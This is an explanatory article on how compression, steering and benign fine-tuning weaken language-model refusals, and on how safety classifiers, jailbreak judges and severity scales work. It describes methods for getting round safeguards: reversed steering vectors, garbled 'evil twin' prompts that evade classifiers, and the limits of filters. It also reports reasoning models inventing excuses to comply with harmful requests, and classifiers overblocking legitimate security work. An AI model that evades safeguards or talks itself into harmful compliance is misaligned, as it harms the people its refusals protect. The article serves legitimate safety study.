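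The risk is harder to see after a pruned model is retrained, which developers usually do briefly to restore its abilities. The choice of training data also affects refusal. One of the four models, a Qwen model, originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mix without safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. Dhoka and colleagues also computed a combined score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. This score barely changed, from (97 + 49) / 2 = 73 for the original model to (50 + 94) / 2 = 72 for the retrained one, although the retrained model refused only about half as many unsafe prompts.

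Heavy pruning can also replace refusals with incoherent replies. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) pruned a model that reads both images and text, and counted incoherent replies separately. Removing 30% of the weights produced few incoherent replies and raised harmful compliance slightly, from 61% to 64%. Removing half the weights reduced genuine refusals from 39% to 22%, but harmful compliance also fell, to 56%, because 22% of the replies were incoherent.

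Researchers have not settled whether refusal depends on a few parts of a model or many. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) build on evidence that it can depend on a small number of neurons, and propose training that spreads it more widely. Elluru and colleagues found that pruning the 30 components most closely tied to refusal did no more harm than pruning 30 at random. Refusal clearly depends on what the pruning method keeps, though. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), a method that protected the parts supporting refusal gave refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning for the same amount of computation. Pruning can even increase refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that safety-trained models refused more often after the removal of weights they use to produce harmful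 content.

### Comparing each copy with its original

Kaya found nothing that predicts which copies will shift, including the number of bits and the loss of text quality. At half the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost exactly as well as before, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. The practical rule is therefore to test every copy against its own original on the same prompts.

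Such a test should include both harmless and harmful prompts, and count the changes in each direction separately. An 8-bit copy is a good comparison because it shows how many labels change when the rate barely changes. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in any rate after correction.

A shift is hard to detect with few prompts. The uncertainty in the shift is roughly the square root of the number of changed labels, divided by the number of prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B that is √101 / 562, or 1.8 points, so a 95% range extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. If the same share of labels changed in a test with 100 prompts, the range would be about 8 points either side, and a real shift of 6 points could easily be mistaken for noise.

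Li and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after every change to a model, including retraining. The original developer can't test copies it has never seen, so the people who make and distribute those copies have to test them.

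## How prompting, steering and training methods can work against safety

Some researchers try to change a model's behavior, for instance to make it less abusive or better at mathematics, whereas developers who compress a model want to preserve its behavior. To change a behavior, researchers choose a way to score it and then adjust the prompt, the activations or the weights until the score improves.

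The same prompting, steering or training method works for almost any behavior that someone can score. If a researcher replaces a score for politeness with a score for abuse, the method that made the model polite will make it abusive. Even when nobody reverses the score, a method may weaken refusal as a side effect that the score doesn't measure.

### Prompts that stand in for other prompts

An early example comes from Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*. They wanted to make GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models, produce less toxic text. They wrote one passage of kind sentences and another, about 900 tokens long, of toxic ones. For each possible next token, the model computes a probability after the kind passage, p⁺, and another after the toxic passage, p⁻. The method then favors tokens with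 a high value of

p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

A token that is three times as likely after the kind passage scores 0.75.

The toxic passage filled most of GPT-2's input space, so Wingate and colleagues compressed it into a short series of vectors trained to affect the model's output in the same way. A single vector often reduced toxicity more than the whole passage. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that extreme compression discards the passage's details and keeps only its general toxicity.

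Swapping the two passages would change the score from 0.75 to 0.25, and the method would then favor toxic words. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the method "can be trivially applied to increase toxicity", but see little additional risk because existing tools could already do much the same. That seems right for GPT-2, since its developers had not trained it to refuse anything.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, asked whether a prompt has to be readable to work. They looked for garbled strings that have nearly the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt, and called these strings evil twins. To measure how similar two prompts are, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the replies that each prompt tends to produce. For an original prompt p* and a substitute p, it is

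D(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where the average runs over replies d that the model gives to p*, and P(d | p) is the probability of the reply d after the prompt p. Suppose a model has only two possible replies. The original prompt produces each of them half the time, and the substitute produces them 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero only if both prompts produce every reply equally often.

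Melamed and colleagues tested 100 everyday instructions, such as a request to name two ways to aerate soil. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 a hundred of the replies to each instruction and had it write a prompt that could have produced them. The best garbled prompts were closer to the original than GPT-4's readable ones in about 92% of cases. For the soil question, the divergence from the original was 3.7 for the garbled prompt and 19.4 for GPT-4's. A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical reply is about 40 times less likely after the garbled prompt than after the original, which is a drop of less than 4% per token over a 100-token reply.

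The twins also worked on models other than the one used to find them. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top score to 75% of them on Google's Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 itself and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku. The original instructions were harmless, so the result doesn't show that twins of harmful requests would get past safeguards. If a model refuses a request, it would also refuse a perfect twin of it. The clearer danger is that a separate safety classifier reading the prompt may not recognize what the garbled text does.

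Melamed and colleagues write in their statement of risks that a malicious user could build a prompt that produces harmful text "while not appearing malicious at surface level". They name two defenses, perplexity filters and paraphrasing. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, which usually includes garbled strings. Paraphrasing rewords the prompt before the model reads it.

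Their experiments lend some support to both. When the search favored fluent text, the resulting prompts matched the originals less well, so a twin natural enough to pass a perplexity filter would probably work less well. Replacing one token also tended to change the output more for a twin than for an ordinary prompt, which suggests that rewording a twin would often break it.

### Steering a model's activations

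Activation steering changes behavior without changing the prompt or the weights. While the model is writing, the developer adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations h:

h′ = h + αv

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to reduce toxicity. They built a vector from the difference between activations on toxic and neutral text, and steered the model away from the toxic side. Steering every token tends to make text less fluent, so they tried steering only a random selection. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity.

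If the vector points from neutral text towards toxic text, subtracting it makes toxic output less likely and adding it makes toxic output more likely. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be reversed in this way and say the same is true of all activation steering. They also used the method to make the models express more fear and sadness, which shows that it can add a behavior as well as remove one. They argue, however, that steering requires access to a model's activations, so it gives users of closed models no new way to attack them.

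Steering can also weaken safety when a company steers its own model for an ordinary purpose and then offers it to the public. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two such purposes and used 400 harmful requests to check for side effects. One purpose was to produce more valid JSON, a format that other software can read. In Llama 2 7B, steering raised the share of valid output from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully from 0% to 11.5%.

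The other aim was to refuse fewer harmless requests. Llama 3 8B refused only 2% of them before steering and none afterwards, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 38.5%. This result is less surprising than the one for JSON, because Xiong and colleagues built the vector from the difference between refusing and complying.

The refusal direction, w, helps explain how a vector for formatting can affect safety. Steering changes a request's refusal score, w · h, to

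w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If α(w · v) is negative, steering lowers the score of every request by the same amount, whatever the vector was for.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models and vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal. On direct harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreaks, the rate rose by up to 57 points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others. For one type of jailbreak, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the models, but almost none of it in the sixth, which was the smallest.

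Removing the overlap from the vectors reduced the effect by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models, so the overlap explains only part of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part that was removed. Either way, a developer can't declare a vector safe just because it doesn't overlap with the refusal direction. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change.

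### Training on harmless material

Training can have the same kind of side effect. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied nine open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion weights, and their developers had trained them further on mathematics, code or similar problems. Before the extra training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests that used no trickery, compared with 60% to 95% afterwards.

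The models' written reasoning often contained an excuse the user had never offered. For example, when one model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, its reasoning included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The models could still identify harmful requests, labeling 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them.

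To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach took 102 hand-checked cases. They kept the reasoning up to the sentence containing the excuse and had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from a direction associated with harmfulness, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect.

However, excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, so something else must have caused many of the rest. The rates of 60% to 95% depend on a strict standard. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted any score above 1 as unsafe, even if the answer was mostly unhelpful and had only one useful detail.

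Adding a small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 science and mathematics problems answered 80.2% of the harmful requests unsafely. When Yong and Bach repeated the training with about 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, the rate fell to 4.9%, with no loss on reasoning tests. In a Llama model, the same approach reduced the rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

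The repair seems to have reduced the Qwen model's tendency to comply, but it didn't stop the model from producing excuses, which still appeared in about 37% of its safe answers. The repair was also less effective against deliberate attacks. On a large public collection of jailbreaks, the repaired model still gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time.

### Which training does the damage

The training method seems to matter as much as the subject being taught. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it tries problems and is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is right. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* and found that supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it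 by 3.

That average makes reinforcement learning look a little safer than it was, because it includes versions of a mathematics model that rarely refused even before the extra training, when it answered 63% of the largest test set harmfully. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights is a better comparison because it originally refused most harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers on the same test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, while two supervised versions reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning did much less damage, but the rise of about 6 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

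A likely reason for the difference is that this kind of reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the size of the penalty and KL is the divergence defined above, applied here to two models instead of two prompts. Cho and colleagues prove that ideal training of this kind would leave safety unchanged if, for any given request, a line of reasoning's chance of success were independent of its chance of being safe. The proof treats each request separately. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on mathematics can change its answers to requests that the reward never covered.

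Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in two models that they list as trained only with reinforcement learning. But Nvidia built one of them from a model that had already had supervised reasoning training, so only the other is clear evidence that self-jailbreaking can occur without such training.

Researchers also disagree about which data are risky. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used supervised training on harmless data to produce 138 new versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. General collections of instructions and answers caused most of the increase. School mathematics and medical questions usually had little effect, although mathematics raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model.

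*RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after training on the same mathematics problems. In Cao and colleagues' tests, that model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after mathematics training. The subject of the training data evidently doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety, and training details that few people would think relevant to safety may determine the outcome.

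The two accounts agree more closely on what happens inside the models. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the new versions. At the end of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the first word of the answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. As with compressed input, the information that a request is harmful remains but leads to refusal less often.

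### When reversing a method adds risk

Whether a reversible method adds risk depends on what the same person could do without it. Someone who can steer an open model normally has its weights and could retrain it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that training on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's refusals, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. Reversing Eshraghi and colleagues' method might save such a person some effort, but it would let them do little that they couldn't already do.

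This argument relies on retraining being easy. Some researchers are trying to build open models whose safeguards survive retraining. If they succeed, steering could become the easier way to remove those safeguards, and its risk would need to be reassessed.

The argument also fails for methods that need only a prompt. Finding an evil twin requires full access to a model, but that can be an open model, and the result may then work on a closed model that the user could never retrain. The added risk is probably still modest, because Melamed and colleagues adapted their search from published jailbreak research, so attackers already had the main tool.

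Side effects are the more serious concern, because people can exploit them without special access or skill. Anyone who can send a prompt to a steered model can take advantage of its weaker refusals. The same is true of a model that a company has fine-tuned on a customer's harmless data, which is the situation Cao and colleagues had in mind. Testing one training run doesn't show whether the next will weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues trained each model three times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and in 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold for weakened refusal while others did not.

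## How safety classifiers set their boundary, and why they leave gaps

A safety classifier may still stop a harmful request when a model's own refusals weaken, but classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

### From a score to a block

A classifier scores the user's prompt, the model's reply, or both for how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or, as with Claude Fable 5, passes the request to a weaker model. The classifier learns what counts as harmful from examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company generates these examples from written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

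Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each request from 0 to 1. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
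| 0.1 | 97 | 3 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 36 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops 12 more harmful requests and blocks another 19,000 harmless ones, or almost 1,600 for each harmful request stopped. At 0.5, the classifier blocks one harmless request in a thousand, but harmful requests are so rare that more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

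The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful request through, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 1,000 times C, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But nobody can reliably estimate H when the harm might come from a biological weapon.

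Developers can avoid estimating H by deciding how many refusals they will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most of Anthropic's experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection, then measured how well the classifiers resisted attack.

### The safety margin and the four categories

For Fable 5, Anthropic set the boundary so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. This created a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models had. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because the mildest ones only move a request into the margin, where it is still blocked.

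According to Anthropic, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. They affected security professionals much more. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told SC Media that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". SC Media also reported that a request to write secure code could trigger the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it trained during the model's suspension in June flagged even more harmless coding and debugging requests.

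Anthropic then published the four categories of cybersecurity request that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
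| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analyzing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

Anthropic prohibits activities that it thinks help attackers far more than defenders, although it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them. Some harmful activities fall outside all four categories. The cybersecurity classifiers are not designed to catch fraud that involves no malware, for example, so stopping it depends on other safeguards.

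The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, but it considered searching for easier flaws low-risk. As competing models improve, the same request can move from high-risk to low-risk.

Anthropic has since moved its own boundary to let Fable 5.1, a later version, look for software flaws. It says this and other refinements cut interventions in its coding tool by about 60% per session. It still sends requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to a weaker model.

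### The same request from different people

A tester hired by a bank to break into its network may need exactly the same code as a thief. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, neither of which is a property of the code. The same is true in biology, where Anthropic cites live vaccines and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop captopril, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

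If 1,000 people send an identical request and 10 of them are attackers, a classifier that sees only the text must give all 1,000 the same score. It can either block the 990 legitimate users or let the 10 attackers through, and more training can't change that. Users' claims in the prompt about who they are don't solve the problem, because the classifier can't check them.

Checking who the users are can help in cases that better text analysis can't resolve. Anthropic offers vetted professionals Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for security and biology. Vetting also produces false positives, however. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations could use it, so equally legitimate researchers elsewhere had to use a weaker model.

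### Bias against text that mentions identity groups

Toxicity filters often give harmless text a high score because of whom it mentions, as an early version of Perspective API did with "I am a gay man". This bias can come from the filter's training comments. Suppose 10% of the comments are abusive, but 60% of those that mention a particular group are, because commenters there mostly mention the group to insult it. The odds that a comment is abusive are then 1 to 9 overall and 3 to 2 if it mentions the group, which is 13.5 times higher. A filter that learns this pattern will treat the group's name as evidence of abuse, even in a friendly sentence.

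Adding harmless comments about the group to the training data addresses the cause of this bias more directly than changing the threshold does. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless comments about the group, but it also lets through more abuse of every kind, and the group's comments remain more likely to be blocked than other people's.

A biased filter used to clean training data is likely to remove some of what members of these groups write about themselves. A language model trained on the remaining text would have less chance to learn from that writing, so the harm can continue after the filter is no longer in use.

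### Why the filter has to be cheap

A classifier has to check every request, including the overwhelming majority that are harmless, so even a little computation per request adds up. Anthropic's first classifiers of this type increased the computation needed to run its models by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues then tried a classifier that reads each reply together with the prompt, which helps it recognize harmful replies that would look harmless on their own. It was harder to defeat but needed about 50% more computation than the earlier classifiers.

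One solution was a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more capable classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded most possibilities and concentrated its computation on the ambiguous ones.

The first stage in Anthropic's final version is a probe that scores the model's activations, much like the refusal score in the compression experiments. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

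This system ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. Out of every million requests, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system would have refused 500 (0.05%). The whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The saving lets more harmful requests through, because the stronger classifier never checks the other 945,000 requests. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the two together catch only about 90%. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the same trade-off in another cascade, where sending more requests to the more compute-intensive stage reduces the number of missed harms.

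Cunningham and colleagues partly offset this loss by combining the probe's score with the second classifier's, since the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic invited people to attack the final system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This is encouraging, but one more discovery would have doubled the new system's rate, so the test gives only a rough measure of how much safer it is.

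The final system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for an earlier cascade without the probe, but used about an eighth as much compute. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the refusal rate can be low overall but much higher for scientists.

### What theory proves about filters

Better engineering can't always make up for a filter having less compute than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

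The proof assumes that the filter works without access to the model's weights or activations, and that innocent prompts are varied. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that they are secure. Finally, Ball and colleagues constructed the model in the proof for this purpose, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived.

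The result therefore doesn't show that filters fail on every model, and it gives no failure rate for any filter in use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that it still matters, because an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the model needs the filter to work on any model. One counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee. They also note that the guard models used in practice, which are classifiers built from language models, are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would be slow and expensive.

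Checking the reply as well as the prompt doesn't restore the guarantee. Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful replies are indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model, as long as the filter can't break the underlying cryptography. This result applies only where harm is hard to recognize from the text, since a filter can look for harm that is obvious to any reader. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients.

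Letting the filter reword prompts, as Melamed and colleagues suggested for garbled text, does not always help either. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for any rewording that a hidden watermark in the text could survive.

These proofs don't cover Anthropic's probe, because it reads the model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, but they don't prove that such access is sufficient.

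### A guard model that reads less

A filter can sometimes detect more harmful conversations when it reads less of each one. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guard models on conversations shortened to only the user's messages. For one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, this reduced the average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173 and raised the share of harmful conversations it detected from 54.9% to 93.8%.

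The other results were much less favorable. Kim tested three guard models, each with three layouts for the shortened text, on a public benchmark of 2,037 conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful conversations that each model detected, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Shortened, best layout | Shortened, worst layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 54.9 | 93.8 | 30.6 |
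| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 99.0 | 87.8 | 67.6 |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | 75.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |

Eight of the nine combinations did worse than the same model with full conversations. The one success, with Qwen3Guard, is hard to interpret because that model's score on full conversations was exactly 54.9% in all three runs. Identical scores are odd for runs with different random seeds, and training may not have affected that baseline.

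Kim also doesn't report how many harmless conversations Qwen3Guard flagged, which matters because a guard that flagged everything would detect 100% of the harmful ones. Kim reports false-alarm rates only for LlamaGuard, on a smaller set of 195 conversations. LlamaGuard detected 98% of the harmful conversations in that set and flagged only 1% to 2% of the harmless ones. On the large benchmark it detected less than a quarter of the harmful ones, so a developer who relied on the small test would have badly overestimated its detection rate.

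Training on the shortened conversations also took far fewer tokens. Kim reports 169,000 tokens for the shortened conversations and 15.7 million for the full ones, a 93-fold difference. But almost half of the larger figure comes from generating the model's replies, which a developer who already had complete conversations would not need to do. Counting only training, the difference is about 50-fold.

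Kim acknowledges that the missing replies may contain important evidence, such as a model starting to comply with a harmful request. Experiments by Cunningham and colleagues suggest this evidence matters, since attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often when the classifier read each reply together with its prompt.

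## How serious a bypass is, and how that is measured

Comparing Anthropic's old and new classifiers required deciding which of the weaknesses that attackers found were serious. Many jailbreak studies avoid that decision and report only an attack success rate. The rate is easy to compare across papers, but it depends heavily on how researchers judge success, and it counts a trivial success the same as a dangerous one.

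### When a reply counts as a success

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often automatic judges mistake compliant but useless replies, such as answers to a slightly different question, for successful attacks. They applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and discarded replies containing a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". They labeled the remaining 330 replies by hand, counting a reply as a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely, clearly and on topic.

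Only 73 of the 330 replies met that standard. Counting every reply without an apology as a success would have given a total more than four times as high.

The table shows how several automatic judges rated the same replies. The counts are calculated from percentages that Huang and colleagues report. The set leaves out plain refusals, so the success rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary study.

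| Judge | Successes recognized (of 73) | Failures counted as successes (of 257) | Accuracy | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark | 72 | 233 | 29.1% | 92.4% |
| Classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 62 | 54 | 80.3% | 35.2% |
| AI judge from HarmBench | 59 | 53 | 79.7% | 33.9% |
| Keyword filter followed by Llama Guard | 0 | 0 | 77.9% | 0% |
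| JailMeter | 69 | 5 | 97.3% | 22.4% |

The measured attack success rate for the same replies ranges from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. Accuracy is a poor guide to which judge to trust. Llama Guard identified none of the successful attacks, yet it was more accurate than four of the other seven existing judges that Huang and colleagues tested, because most of the attacks had failed.

JailMeter, their own judge, removes irrelevant text before it decides. One AI agent splits the reply into pieces and another selects the pieces that bear on the original question. Two more agents score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the system revises it until

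quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

stops improving, where β sets the penalty for leftover padding. A final agent then judges only the selected text. That agent working alone on the full reply was right 87.9% of the time, so the selection accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

The comparison favors JailMeter, because Huang and colleagues labeled the replies by the standard they built JailMeter to apply. Some of the other judges look for harmful content or violations of a company's policy, and a reply can be harmful without being complete. Half of a dangerous answer counts as a failure by that standard, although it might help someone who already knows the other half. The standard also doesn't require the answer to be correct, so complete instructions that wouldn't work count as a success.

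A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model has strong safeguards. When Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, some smaller ones had lower rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated prompts well enough to produce a useful answer.

### Which model the researchers tested

Unreliable judges are one of nine pitfalls that Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for in research on language models and security in *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Two reviewers checked each of the 72 relevant papers from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

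Of the 72 papers, eight relied throughout on labels from an AI model without checking them, and five of those acknowledged the problem. Fifty-three never described the model precisely enough for anyone else to identify the exact version, and none of them mentioned this. Fourteen generalized from the models they tested to other models without evidence, and 19 more did so in part. These counts describe security research in general better than jailbreak research, because only 38 of the papers study the security or safety of language models themselves. The others use the models for tasks such as finding software flaws.

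Evertz and colleagues also showed that the exact version of a model can change the result. They gave each model a key, told it to keep the key secret, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next version in 16.1%. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B from different sources leaked it in 15.5% and 58.2%. A paper that named only the model and the number of bits could have reported either figure. There is no obvious reason to expect jailbreak rates to be more stable, although leaking a key is a different failure from answering a harmful question.

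### What attackers could already do

Even with a perfect judge and a precisely identified model, an attack success rate says nothing about marginal risk, which is the harm a bypass makes possible beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the bypass − expected harm without it

A jailbreak that works 1% of the time but obtains information no other source provides may be far more dangerous than one that works 90% of the time but obtains only what any textbook contains. The textbook information carries almost no marginal risk, and an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If attempts are independent, 100 attempts at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), unless the model's provider notices the pattern and closes the account.

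Estimating the second term requires finding out what attackers can do with their own skills, public tools and other AI models. None of the judges in the JailMeter comparison measures this, because they examine only a question and a reply, and neither contains that information.

### A draft severity scale

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that starts with marginal risk. It was developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has four axes.

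| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the known jailbreak to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
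| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak receives the lowest level, CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "Informational". Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. The higher levels are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each of these to be several times as serious as the one below it.

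The assessor can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method was narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if the weakness becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

The scale accounts for useless replies better than an attack success rate does. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs that expertise. The draft also separates skill in cybersecurity from skill in prompting, so a jailbreak could help only cybersecurity novices and still be very easy to use.

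When the scores are added, however, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, even though the first gives its user abilities close to an expert's. The assessor can correct this problem by raising the level, but is not required to.

The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a company to understate how serious a jailbreak of its own model is. But a company that does its own scoring also chooses which tools to compare the model with, and a choice that favors the company can reduce the capability gain to zero before the other axes are considered. The scale would therefore be more credible if someone other than the developer made that comparison.

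### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could. Because the jailbreak gives an attacker a new capability, the assessor considers the other axes and assigns a more severe level.

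In the third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw, Log4Shell, after a jailbreak. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. The three examples differ only in the tools available to everyone else, since the model does the same thing in each.

A severity level needs a date because an old one may be too high. The level can also rise without any change in the model, because publishing a confidential jailbreak raises the jailbreak's discoverability score.

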